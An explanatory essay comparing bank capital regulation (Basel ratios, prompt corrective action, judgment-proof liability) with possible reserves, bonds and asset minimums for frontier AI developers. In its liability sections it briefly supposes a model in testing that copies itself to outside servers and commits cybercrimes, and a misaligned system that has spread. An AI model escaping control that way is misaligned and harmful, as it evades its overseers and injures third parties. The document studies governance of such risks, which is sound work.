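# What could play the part of bank capital for frontier AI developers?

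## What does capital do for a bank, and how much must a bank hold?

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses first. The rest is debt, mostly deposits. When a bank loses more than its owners put in, depositors, other lenders or the state bear the rest of the loss, so regulators almost everywhere require owners to supply a minimum share of the funding. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sets the international standards for that share.

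A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some writers on AI policy look to banking because banks, too, can cause losses far larger than their owners' stake, and because supervisors have spent nearly four decades working on international rules that make owners bear more of those losses.

### A loss on the balance sheet

Take a bank with assets of 1,000 (the unit does not matter): 400 in government bonds, 300 in mortgages and 300 in loans to companies. Depositors and other lenders have supplied 964 of the money, and shareholders the other 36. Capital is what remains after subtracting debts from assets:

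$$\text{capital} = \text{assets} - \text{liabilities} = 1{,}000 - 964 = 36$$

Suppose some of the companies fail to repay, and the bank writes its company loans down by 20. Its assets are now worth 980 and it still owes 964, so its capital falls to 16 and the depositors lose nothing. If the write-down were 50 instead, the bank would have assets of 950 against debts of 964. It would be insolvent, and someone other than the shareholders would have to cover the shortfall of 14.

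A bank's capital grows when it keeps profits and shrinks when it makes losses. Danielsson (2026), in *Financial Regulations*, describes a bank that starts with 1,000 from its shareholders, earns 100 in each of four years, loses 250 in another and ends with 1,150. Danielsson also notes that capital is for unexpected losses. Banks make separate provision for the defaults they expect each year.

Capital is easily mistaken for cash in a vault, and the usual phrase, that banks "hold" capital, encourages the mistake. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) puts it first in a list of 44 flawed claims about banking and gives examples. At a US Senate hearing in December 2023, Senator Tim Scott described proposed rules as "requiring more capital on the sidelines", leaving fewer dollars to lend. A *New York Times* story the next month described capital as "cash-like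 assets". The mistake also appears in professional literature, such as *A Brief History of the Basel Framework*, which uses "adequate reserves" where it should say "capital".

The example bank has already put its shareholders' 36, along with the lenders' 964, into bonds, mortgages and loans. Capital is a source of funding, whereas reserves, meaning cash and deposits at the central bank, are an asset and fall under separate rules. Cash lets a bank pay depositors who want their money today, but it doesn't reduce the bank's losses. Admati and Hellwig illustrate the difference with a bank that has $97 billion of deposits, $3 billion of equity (shareholders' money) and $15 billion of its assets in cash. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion of assets and owes $97 billion, so it is insolvent despite its cash. With $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of equity, the same loss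 would leave the bank with $11 billion of equity, leaving it solvent.

A higher capital requirement therefore does not stop banks from lending the money they raise as capital. In 2010 the British Bankers' Association warned that reforms requiring £700 billion more capital would reduce lending by £700 billion. Admati and Hellwig reply that the banks could have raised that sum from shareholders and lent it out. Banks can also comply by lending less, so the effect on borrowers depends partly on how banks meet the requirement.

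### Risk weights and the two ratios

Company loans are more likely to go bad than the bonds of a solvent government, and the main capital rule takes account of this. Each asset has a risk weight, the percentage by which a bank multiplies it, according to its supposed risk, before working out the requirement. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets. If $A_i$ is the amount of each kind of asset and $w_i$ its weight, then

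$$\text{risk-weighted assets} = \sum_i w_i A_i \qquad\qquad \text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

Suppose that government bonds carry a weight of 0%, mortgages 50% and company loans 100%. The example bank then looks like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 400 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
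| Company loans | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 450 |

With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank needs 8% of 450, which is 36. That is exactly what its shareholders have supplied.

The actual weights are more detailed. Danielsson lists 0% for governments with the best credit ratings, 20% for a company rated AAA and 150% for one rated below BB-, while a mortgage that is small relative to the value of the house can get 20%. The rulebook sets these standard weights. With its supervisor's approval, a bank may instead set the weights for some assets using an internal model, which is its own statistical model of risk. Banks have an obvious interest in models that produce low weights.

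Regulators distinguish three kinds of capital, which the example treats as one. Common equity tier 1 is, roughly, ordinary shares and retained profits. Additional tier 1 consists mainly of bonds with no repayment date, which turn into shares or lose their value when the bank gets into trouble. Tier 2 is mostly long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts. It is unclear how well the kinds between shares and ordinary debt absorb losses. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss regulator wiped out 16.5 billion francs of its additional tier 1 bonds, while shareholders still received shares in UBS, the bank that took it over. A Swiss court revoked the write-off order in October 2025, and the regulator has appealed. Admati and Hellwig distrust all such hybrids and attribute their place in the rules to industry lobbying.

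The other ratio drops the weights. The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* defines the leverage ratio as

$$\text{leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{tier 1 capital}}{\text{total exposure}} \geq 3\%$$

Total exposure covers the bank's assets and commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. The example bank has no such commitments, so its leverage ratio is 36 divided by 1,000, or 3.6%. The 3% minimum would require capital of only 30. The risk-based rule requires more, so it determines how much capital the bank must hold. The Basel Committee intends the leverage ratio as a "backstop", a simple requirement that sets the minimum when the risk-based one is too low.

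### Basel I, II and III

The committee was set up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany disturbed currency and banking markets. It has no formal powers, and its standards bind a bank only once the bank's country has written them into law or regulation. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, capital became the committee's main concern in the early 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis had raised fears that the big international banks' capital ratios were falling as their risks grew, and members also wanted to remove the competitive advantage that lax national rules gave some banks. The accord of July 1988, now known as Basel I, called for capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. It covered only credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. An amendment in 1996 added market risk, the risk of losses from price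 movements, and for the first time let banks use internal models to calculate a capital requirement.

Basel II followed in June 2004. The Council on Foreign Relations, following Daniel Tarullo's account, attributes the overhaul to US banks packaging more of their mortgages and other loans into securities, and to new techniques that global banks had developed for measuring their own risk. The committee kept the 8% minimum but tried to make the denominator track risk more closely, and it extended the use of internal models to credit risk. It also added a charge for operational risk, such as fraud or failed systems. These minimum requirements were the first of three "pillars"; the other two were supervisors' review of each bank and public disclosure.

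The financial crisis of 2007–09 exposed banks with too little capital and cash, and by its peak many investors and officials had stopped believing the ratios that banks reported. The Basel Committee responded with Basel III, which it agreed in 2010. The committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the current minimums: common equity tier 1 of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, tier 1 of 6% and total capital of 8%. A conservation buffer of 2.5%, held in common equity, is added to these minimums. A bank can dip into the buffer without breaching the minimum, but it then faces limits on payouts to shareholders. Supervisors can add up to 2.5% during credit booms, and the largest global banks must add between 1% and 3.5%. Basel III also introduced the 3% leverage ratio. In 2017 the committee completed the package by adding an output floor, which requires model-based risk-weighted assets to be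 at least 72.5% of the figure under standard weights.

With the conservation buffer, the example bank would need 10.5% of 450, or 47.25. Its 36 is a bare minimum, and few real banks would run so close to it. Danielsson puts the average common equity ratio of large international banks near 14% of risk-weighted assets in 2025. Capital ratios are lower when measured against total exposure. JPMorgan Chase had a leverage ratio of 5.8% at the end of 2025, and Danielsson calculates that a loss of about $153 billion would reduce it to 3%.

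The final parts of Basel III are not yet in force everywhere. The European Union has applied most of them since January 2025, and the United Kingdom's version starts in January 2027. US regulators issued a new proposal in March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

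Whether these minimums are high enough is a long-running dispute. Admati and Hellwig argue that banks would be much safer if they funded at least 15% of their total assets with equity, and note that healthy companies outside banking rarely have less than 25%, though no regulator requires it. Bankers object that equity is expensive because shareholders want higher returns than lenders do. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders want those returns because they bear most of the risk, and that spreading the same risk over more equity lowers the return they require on each dollar. Much of debt's remaining advantage comes from tax relief on interest and from government guarantees. Taxpayers fund these savings for banks, so they are a weak argument for letting banks borrow more.

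### Four jobs

Capital's most familiar function is to absorb losses. For that purpose alone, it hardly matters who provides the money, as long as it is available and its providers are repaid only after depositors.

Capital also gives owners something to lose, which can discourage them from taking bad gambles. Suppose the example bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 80. The gamble loses 10 on average, but shareholders can lose no more than their stake. With capital of 36, they gain 60 or lose 36, an average gain of 12, while depositors or the state stand to lose the other 44. With capital of 100, shareholders would bear the whole loss of 80 and would turn the gamble down. This is a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Admati (2024), commenting on the proposed US rules, argued that debt lets banks shift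 some of their costs and risks to others this way. Depositors with a government guarantee have little reason to charge a reckless bank more, as other lenders might.

Third, capital requirements limit a bank's growth. At 8%, capital of 36 supports at most 450 of risk-weighted assets. To make another 100 of company loans, the example bank must raise 8 of new capital by keeping profits or selling shares. The risk-based rule doesn't limit its purchases of government bonds, which have a weight of 0%. Only the leverage ratio does, by capping total assets at 1,200.

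Capital requirements can also restrict lending at a bad time. Danielsson describes a loan to a luxury goods company with a risk weight of 20% in good years. In a recession, the company's sales fall and the bank's model raises the weight to 40%, while losses elsewhere reduce the bank's capital. The bank therefore cuts lending just when the economy needs credit. Extra capital built up in good years is supposed to soften this effect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, banks were reluctant to use these buffers even when the authorities urged them to, partly because they feared how the market would interpret it.

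Finally, supervisors can act when a bank's capital ratio falls, and US law makes much of this automatic. Under prompt corrective action, a system Congress created in 1991, every insured bank falls into one of five tiers. The thresholds below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) applies to national banks, as it stood in June 2026.

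| Tier | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
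| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets |

A bank must pass every test in that tier's row to reach either of the top two tiers. The leverage ratio here is an older US measure that divides tier 1 capital by average total assets. The biggest banks must also meet the 3% Basel version.

The consequences get harsher down the table, as set out in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) enforcement manual. An undercapitalized bank may not pay dividends. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, its assets may grow only within limits, and it needs permission to buy other firms or enter new lines of business. In the next tier down, the bank may not raise senior executives' pay above their recent average without approval, and supervisors can make it shrink, sell shares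 or replace its managers. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, its supervisor has 90 days to place it under a receiver or conservator, or to document why another course would work better. The FDIC says the aim is to deal with troubled banks at the least long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. The last threshold is therefore 2% rather than zero, so that the supervisor steps in while the owners still have some money left to lose.

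Under these rules the example bank is undercapitalized even before any losses. Its capital ratio of 8% is adequate, but its leverage ratio of 3.6% is below the US minimum of 4%. If it loses 10 on its company loans, its capital falls to 26, its capital ratio to 5.9% and its leverage ratio to 2.6%, which makes it significantly undercapitalized. A loss of 17, less than 2% of its assets, puts it in the bottom tier.

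All this depends on someone noticing the loss. A bank's tier depends largely on figures it reports each quarter, although the OCC can also treat a bank as one tier lower, but not as in the bottom tier, if it finds the bank unsafe or badly run. Admati and Hellwig estimate that Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had unacknowledged losses of more than 8% of its assets. These losses exceeded its equity, so the bank was already insolvent, but a trigger based on reported capital cannot respond to losses that the reported figure leaves out.

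## Which of capital's jobs would need doing at an AI developer?

### Who loses when a model does harm

When a bank fails, most of the people who lose money had a contract with it, such as a deposit or a bond, and the law sets the order in which they get paid. An AI developer's failure can also cost its lenders and shareholders money. But writers who look to bank regulation for ideas worry mostly about the harm a model might do to people who never dealt with the company.

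Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a developer's customers from those that hurt third parties. A coding agent might introduce a bug into a customer's core systems and cause widespread shutdowns. That customer can switch to a rival, so the developer has some reason to be careful regardless of the law. Trout also imagines a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims of those crimes aren't the developer's customers, so they can't respond by switching to a rival.

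Capital in the accounting sense would do little for them. Apart from off-balance-sheet commitments, the example bank can lose at most its 1,000 of assets, so a regulator can compare its 36 of capital with a known maximum loss. The harm an AI developer might cause has no such maximum, and it generally appears on the balance sheet only after it has happened. A developer with no debts would have a leverage ratio of about 100% and could still cause damage worth many times its assets.

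Money cannot repair some of that damage. It can replace equipment and lost wages, but it cannot compensate the dead, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because few if any parties would be left to hold accountable. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. For harms that money cannot repair, a substitute for capital is useful only if it makes the disaster less likely. Trout adds that if smaller catastrophes and extinction have related causes, work that prevents the former should also reduce the risk of the latter.

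### Why limited assets weaken deterrence

Capital's second job is to give owners something to lose. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court might award against it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this changes behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

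In Shavell's model, $x$ is the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident and $L$ the harm. A company has assets $y$, which are smaller than $L$, and must pay for any harm it causes as far as it can. If it cares only about average outcomes, its goal differs from society's in one term:

$$\text{society minimises } x + p(x)L \qquad\qquad \text{the company minimises } x + p(x)y$$

Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. (These figures are invented.) A safety programme costing $0.5 billion a year would halve that chance.

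| Yearly cost, $ billion | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| To society | 2% of 100 = 2.0 | 0.5 + 1% of 100 = 1.5 |
| To the developer | 2% of 20 = 0.4 | 0.5 + 1% of 20 = 0.7 |

The programme saves society $0.5 billion a year on average but costs the developer $0.3 billion, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. The bank's shareholders took their gamble for the same reason, since depositors stood to bear losses, as the victims do here.

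The developer would run the programme if it had more than $50 billion at stake, since 1% of $50 billion is $0.5 billion. The stake can therefore be smaller than the whole harm and still change the decision, though a more expensive programme would need a larger stake. The stake needed also depends on the liability rule. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts regard the programme as reasonable care, running it removes the whole liability, and a stake of $25 billion is enough. Shavell proves the general version of this result. The result depends on courts being able to say what reasonable care is, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

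Real companies seem to respond this way. Trout reports that empirical studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the effect, and that compulsory insurance can help.

### Could developers pay?

Whether the problem applies to frontier developers depends on how much they own and how much harm one expects. Trout tested each developer against a sudden liability of $20 billion. That is roughly the most cover any company can buy from commercial insurers, and he did not intend it as an estimate of the damage.

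| Developer | Trout's view of a $20 billion liability, from mid-2025 figures |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Could pay: each has net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions |
| xAI | Better placed than other startups, with Elon Musk's backing and a supercomputer |
| OpenAI | Unclear: probably short of cash, and dependent on investors' willingness to add more |
| Anthropic | Plausibly insolvent, but the likeliest of the smaller startups to raise the money |
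| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Plausibly insolvent |

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting developers' decisions. He gives more weight to the race for market share, the high upfront cost of safety research that also benefits rivals, the industry's shared reputation, and founders' overconfidence. In support, he offers his gut feeling that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times.

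That answer is an intuition, and the question is about cash, which a company can borrow. A rule that made owners forfeit $80 billion of their own money after a disaster might affect them more. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which he says did not fund the research. His article ends by favouring compulsory insurance for catastrophes, but this finding weakens the best-known argument for it, so the finding is hard to attribute to his employer's interest.

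The result depends on the size of the harm. Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. He argues that AI could cause a worse catastrophe than either, and that no single firm could cover a sufficiently large one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives liability a much larger role than Trout does, arguing that it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. According to Trout, both Weil's work and Trout's own earlier papers treated judgment-proofness (firms' inability to pay the full damages they owe) as the industry's main distortion.

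In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address harms so large that no court could collect compensation for them. A developer whose model does limited harm would also pay for the disaster it might have caused. Weil concedes that this fails if the disaster comes without warning.

Trout's figures have dated quickly. In mid-2025 Anthropic was a private company worth about $60 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), drawing on the company's filing with US regulators, reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available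 in cash, short-term investments and credit. Its first public share sale, in November, and a private placement then raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Anthropic could now pay $20 billion several times over, and on paper it could cover damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

Others have claims on that money. The filing discloses about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). If a disaster bankrupted the company, its suppliers would probably be creditors alongside the victims.

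OpenAI is harder to assess. It had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026). Its net loss was about $38.5 billion, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Much of the difference between the net loss and the $21 billion operating loss came from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, puts its total assets at the end of 2025 at just over $50 billion, about half of it cash, so a $20 billion liability would have taken most of the cash.

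OpenAI has since raised $122 billion. In November it reportedly added $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). But unverified projections put its cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027*, 2026). OpenAI could probably cover Trout's $20 billion today, but it is doubtful that it could cover a Katrina-sized loss without new money from investors.

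These valuations overstate what victims could collect. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price depends on the profits investors expect, and a disaster big enough to produce enormous claims would probably destroy many of those expectations. Trout raised the same doubt about OpenAI, whose backers might sell if it faced a large liability. Even the full $1.75 trillion is only about a ninth of Friedman's pandemic figure.

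### What the law makes developers pay

Assets at risk deter a developer only if courts would take them. In the United States, victims of AI rely mainly on ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and usually have to prove negligence or a defective product. In November 2025, seven families brought suits alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes these suits as some of the earliest tests of developers' liability. They concern harm to individuals, and we can still only guess how courts would handle a catastrophe with thousands of victims and a disputed cause. Liability also cannot cover every harm. Weil notes in his LawAI post that courts could not sensibly hold the developer that starts a race liable for the damage the race later does.

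Members of Congress have proposed more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which was law as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whom market pressure protects least. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

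Wider liability would raise the damages that a court might award, but would not by itself give a developer more money to pay them. Damages would therefore exceed the developer's assets more often.

### Growth and the race between developers

Nothing at an AI developer does capital's third job, limiting growth. That job may matter more in AI than in banking, because competition pushes developers so hard to grow. Trout estimated that OpenAI spent over half its 2024 budget on research and development, about 150% of its revenue, and expected the ratios to last. They held in 2025, when OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development out of $34 billion in total costs, according to its accounts.

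Competition rewards some kinds of safety work. Customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up, so a developer that fixes the problem wins business. Research on rare catastrophes brings no such reward, and Trout argues that developers neglect it. He cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. The survey is weaker evidence than the rest because it measures what experts want, not what developers spend. As Friedman describes it, a developer that moves money and computing power to safety on its own risks losing ground to rivals that do not. A requirement on every frontier developer would reduce that risk, at least among the companies it covered.

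But a fixed sum of money would barely slow the leading developers. Trout's $20 billion is about a sixth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale and private placement. Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, may be the tighter constraint. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals.

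### Acting before the damage

The fourth job is to make supervisors step in while the owners still have something to lose. A developer's financial ratios would be a poor trigger for this, since its revenue and share price may be highest just after it releases its most capable, and possibly most dangerous, model.

Other warnings exist, but often nobody has to act on them. The two US agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents cannot require developers to file them, according to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts parts of Basel III to AI and proposes its own risk metrics. The European Union's AI Act does require testing and serious-incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models, but models that a company builds purely for its own use largely fall outside formal rules. A bank in trouble cannot rewrite the rule that says when its supervisor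 must act, whereas AI developers can remove the thresholds they have set for themselves. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policies included commitments to pause, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced these with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

### Where the banking analogy breaks

Mehta lists four ways the analogy fails, starting with measurement. A bank's capital is its assets minus its liabilities, and an auditor can check both. People can dispute the valuations, as Silicon Valley Bank showed, but they agree on the formula. AI capability has no such accounting identity. If a developer understates how dangerous a model is, no other line in its accounts has to change.

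Markets also do not continuously reprice the danger. Since Mehta wrote, Anthropic has listed on the Nasdaq, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors now price these companies every trading day, but this helps less than it might seem to, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. In the worked example, a well-informed investor would subtract the developer's expected loss of $0.4 billion a year and ignore the other $1.6 billion, which falls on outsiders.

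Credit booms build up over years, whereas Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters. If a developer reported quarterly, as US banks do on their capital, it could train and deploy a new model between two reports.

When a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can act as lender of last resort and stop a panic. Nobody has an equivalent tool for a misaligned AI system that has already spread, so preventing the failure matters more. Mehta admits that adopting ratios and buffers without the conditions that support them in banking might import only "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance. He replies that regulators can copy what a banking rule does without copying its form, provided they treat the AI measures as estimates to test and correct.

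### Tests for a substitute

Money cannot repair the worst harms, and the richest developers can already pay for moderate ones. A substitute for capital should therefore earn more credit for changing what developers do than for building up a fund, although victims of a survivable disaster would still need the fund. Six questions follow for any candidate:

1. How much money would reach victims after a disaster that had also wrecked the developer's share price?
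2. Would the developer's owners and managers lose more if they took more risk, or would someone else bear the cost?
3. Would the requirement grow with the developer's models, and would it restrain a company that can raise more than $100 billion from investors?
4. Would it warn a regulator early, and oblige someone to act on the warning?
5. Could an outsider check the developer's figures, and how easily could the developer improve them without becoming safer?
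6. Would it shut out smaller companies whose work is worth having? Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that rules of this kind can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when that is undesirable.

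## Could a developer be made to hold reserves or post a bond?

A regulator that wants a developer to have money ready for a disaster could start with a minimum-equity rule like that for banks. Under a reserve rule, the developer would keep cash or safe securities in a separate account for future claims. A liability bond is money or a guarantee that the developer posts with someone else in advance and forfeits if specified harm occurs. The guarantee usually comes from a surety, a company that charges a fee for promising to pay if its client does not.

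| | Who holds the money | If the developer goes bankrupt | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equity | Nobody: the developer has already spent it on chips, buildings and other assets | Victims compete with suppliers and lenders for whatever the assets fetch | Owners may take out anything above the minimum |
| Separate reserve | The developer or a trustee | An account the developer owns generally goes to all its creditors; a trust for victims generally does not | A valid claim, or a fall in the requirement |
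| Liability bond | A regulator, or a surety that has promised to pay | The money or promise survives, unless the surety fails too | Proof that the danger has passed |

### A reserve based on revenue

In 2026 Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed a reserve modelled on the Basel rules. It would equal a percentage of a developer's revenue from tokens, the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for. Chatwell's illustrative percentages rise as models become more capable and harder to verify.

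| Tier | Kind of model | Outputs with a formal proof of correctness | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, with verified limits on what it can output | More than 80% | 1–3% |
| 2 | General frontier model that has passed standard tests and outside attempts to make it misbehave | Some | 5–10% |
| 3 | Highly capable, able to act on its own, with reasoning nobody can verify | Few or none | 20–35% or more |

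Chatwell describes banks as placing their capital at the central bank, a common confusion of capital with cash. The proposal would therefore create a reserve rather than a capital requirement, and it does not settle who would hold the money. The reserve is meant to change developers' behavior well before any disaster. A developer with an opaque model would have to lock up more money, investors would value the company lower, and managers would spend more time making the next model verifiable. Chatwell also expects the reserve for an opaque model to grow faster than revenue. A fixed percentage of revenue cannot do that, so regulators would have to keep raising the rate, which the open-ended top tier would let them do.

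One reader objected that banks hold capital because their lending exposes the economy to direct financial risk, whereas AI companies cause financial damage only indirectly. The reader added that people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that money is the part policymakers can control and "probably the only stick they have". Chatwell thought fines would work less well because developers wouldn't save for them in advance, since doing so would lower their return on equity.

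The point about lending is weak, because a chemical plant that lends to nobody can still poison a river and go bankrupt. The point about extinction is stronger, and Chatwell largely concedes it. But a government doesn't have to rely on financial pressure alone, since it can also block a release.

The sums would be modest. If all of Anthropic's $17 billion of third-quarter revenue counted and fell in the top tier, a rate of 20–35% would give a reserve of $3.4 billion to $6 billion. Some of that revenue comes from flat-rate subscriptions rather than tokens. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, so a rule would also have to specify how to treat those sales. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, so if it had paid in at the top-tier rate every quarter since January, it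 would have had between $6.7 billion and $11.7 billion in reserve by the end of September.

One quarter's reserve would cover 3–5% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Even the nine-month figure is less than the $20 billion liability that Trout used as a test. Victims might not get all of the money either. Shavell cites a 2002 survey in which only 42% of the money paid out through the US tort system reached victims, and lawyers took much of the rest.

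Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A model still in testing earns nothing, so it would add nothing to the reserve, even if it escaped. Price cuts would shrink the reserve without making any model safer. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while usage rose. At top-tier rates, this would have cut the reserve by $120 million to $210 million.

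### When a minimum keeps out the wrong companies

A regulator could instead set a flat minimum and bar any developer with less. Shavell worked out in 2005 when such a rule does good. To his earlier model, with care $x$, accident probability $p(x)$, harm $L$ and assets $y$, he added $g$, the gain from the activity:

$$\text{takes part if } g \geq x + p(x)\,y \qquad\qquad \text{should take part only if } g \geq x + p(x)\,L$$

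Developers with the fewest assets take the least care and are the most likely to take part when they shouldn't, so a minimum asset requirement removes the worst risks first. But it also excludes some developers whose work is worth more than the harm they can be expected to cause, even with so little care.

In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs 100 and happens with a probability of 10%, however much care anyone takes, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of the parties would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, and one-third would gain 15 and should go ahead. A party with assets of 50 expects to lose 5, which deters those who would gain only 5. A minimum asset requirement of 50 therefore keeps out everyone who should stay out. It also bars anyone who would gain 15 but owns less than 50, and society loses a net gain of 5 each time.

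Shavell proves that the best minimum is always below the full harm. Suppose the full harm is 100 and the regulator sets the minimum slightly lower. The parties this lets in have nearly 100 at stake, so hardly any of them will take part when they shouldn't, and those with worthwhile projects can now go ahead. He also shows that a minimum is justified only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm if nobody took care. People disagree enormously about both quantities for frontier AI, so this condition doesn't settle whether a regulator should set a minimum.

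The model is about individuals, but Shavell thinks much of it applies to firms, with some changes. Firms can raise money to meet a minimum asset requirement, so excluding those with too few assets does less damage and the minimum can be higher. They can also shield assets from liability, for example by moving them to another company. Where the victims are a firm's own customers, a minimum tends to do more harm than good, because customers already take the danger into account when they buy. That is a reason to aim any such rule at harm to people who aren't customers.

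In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh change one assumption, so that care affects how much harm an accident does instead of how likely it is. Banning judgment-proof parties altogether can then be best. AI developers can take both kinds of care. Testing a model before release makes an accident less likely, and being able to shut it down quickly limits the damage.

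In Shavell's basic model, the minimum determines only who takes part, and anyone who already meets it behaves as before. Anthropic would meet any minimum near Trout's $20 billion without changing its behavior.

### Deposits against the worst case

Environmental economists have proposed something much more demanding. In 1990 Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, argued that existing regulation led to legal confrontation, obfuscation and government intrusion into firms, and suppressed innovation. They wanted companies to pay a deposit instead. Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, set out the steps:

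1. A regulator, advised by independent scientists, estimates the worst damage an activity could do.
2. The company posts a bond for that amount before it starts.
3. If the company can show, over an agreed period, that the damage is smaller, it gets the difference back with part of the interest.
4. If damage occurs, the bond pays for repairs and possibly for compensation.

A bond works like the deposit on a glass bottle. The buyer pays in advance for possible litter and has to return the bottle to recover the money. The company likewise has to prove that its activity is safe, so it has a reason to pay for research into the danger. Frontier AI closely resembles the activities Perrings considers in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, which have no precedent, so there is no record from which to calculate probabilities and the only evidence comes from experiments done beforehand.

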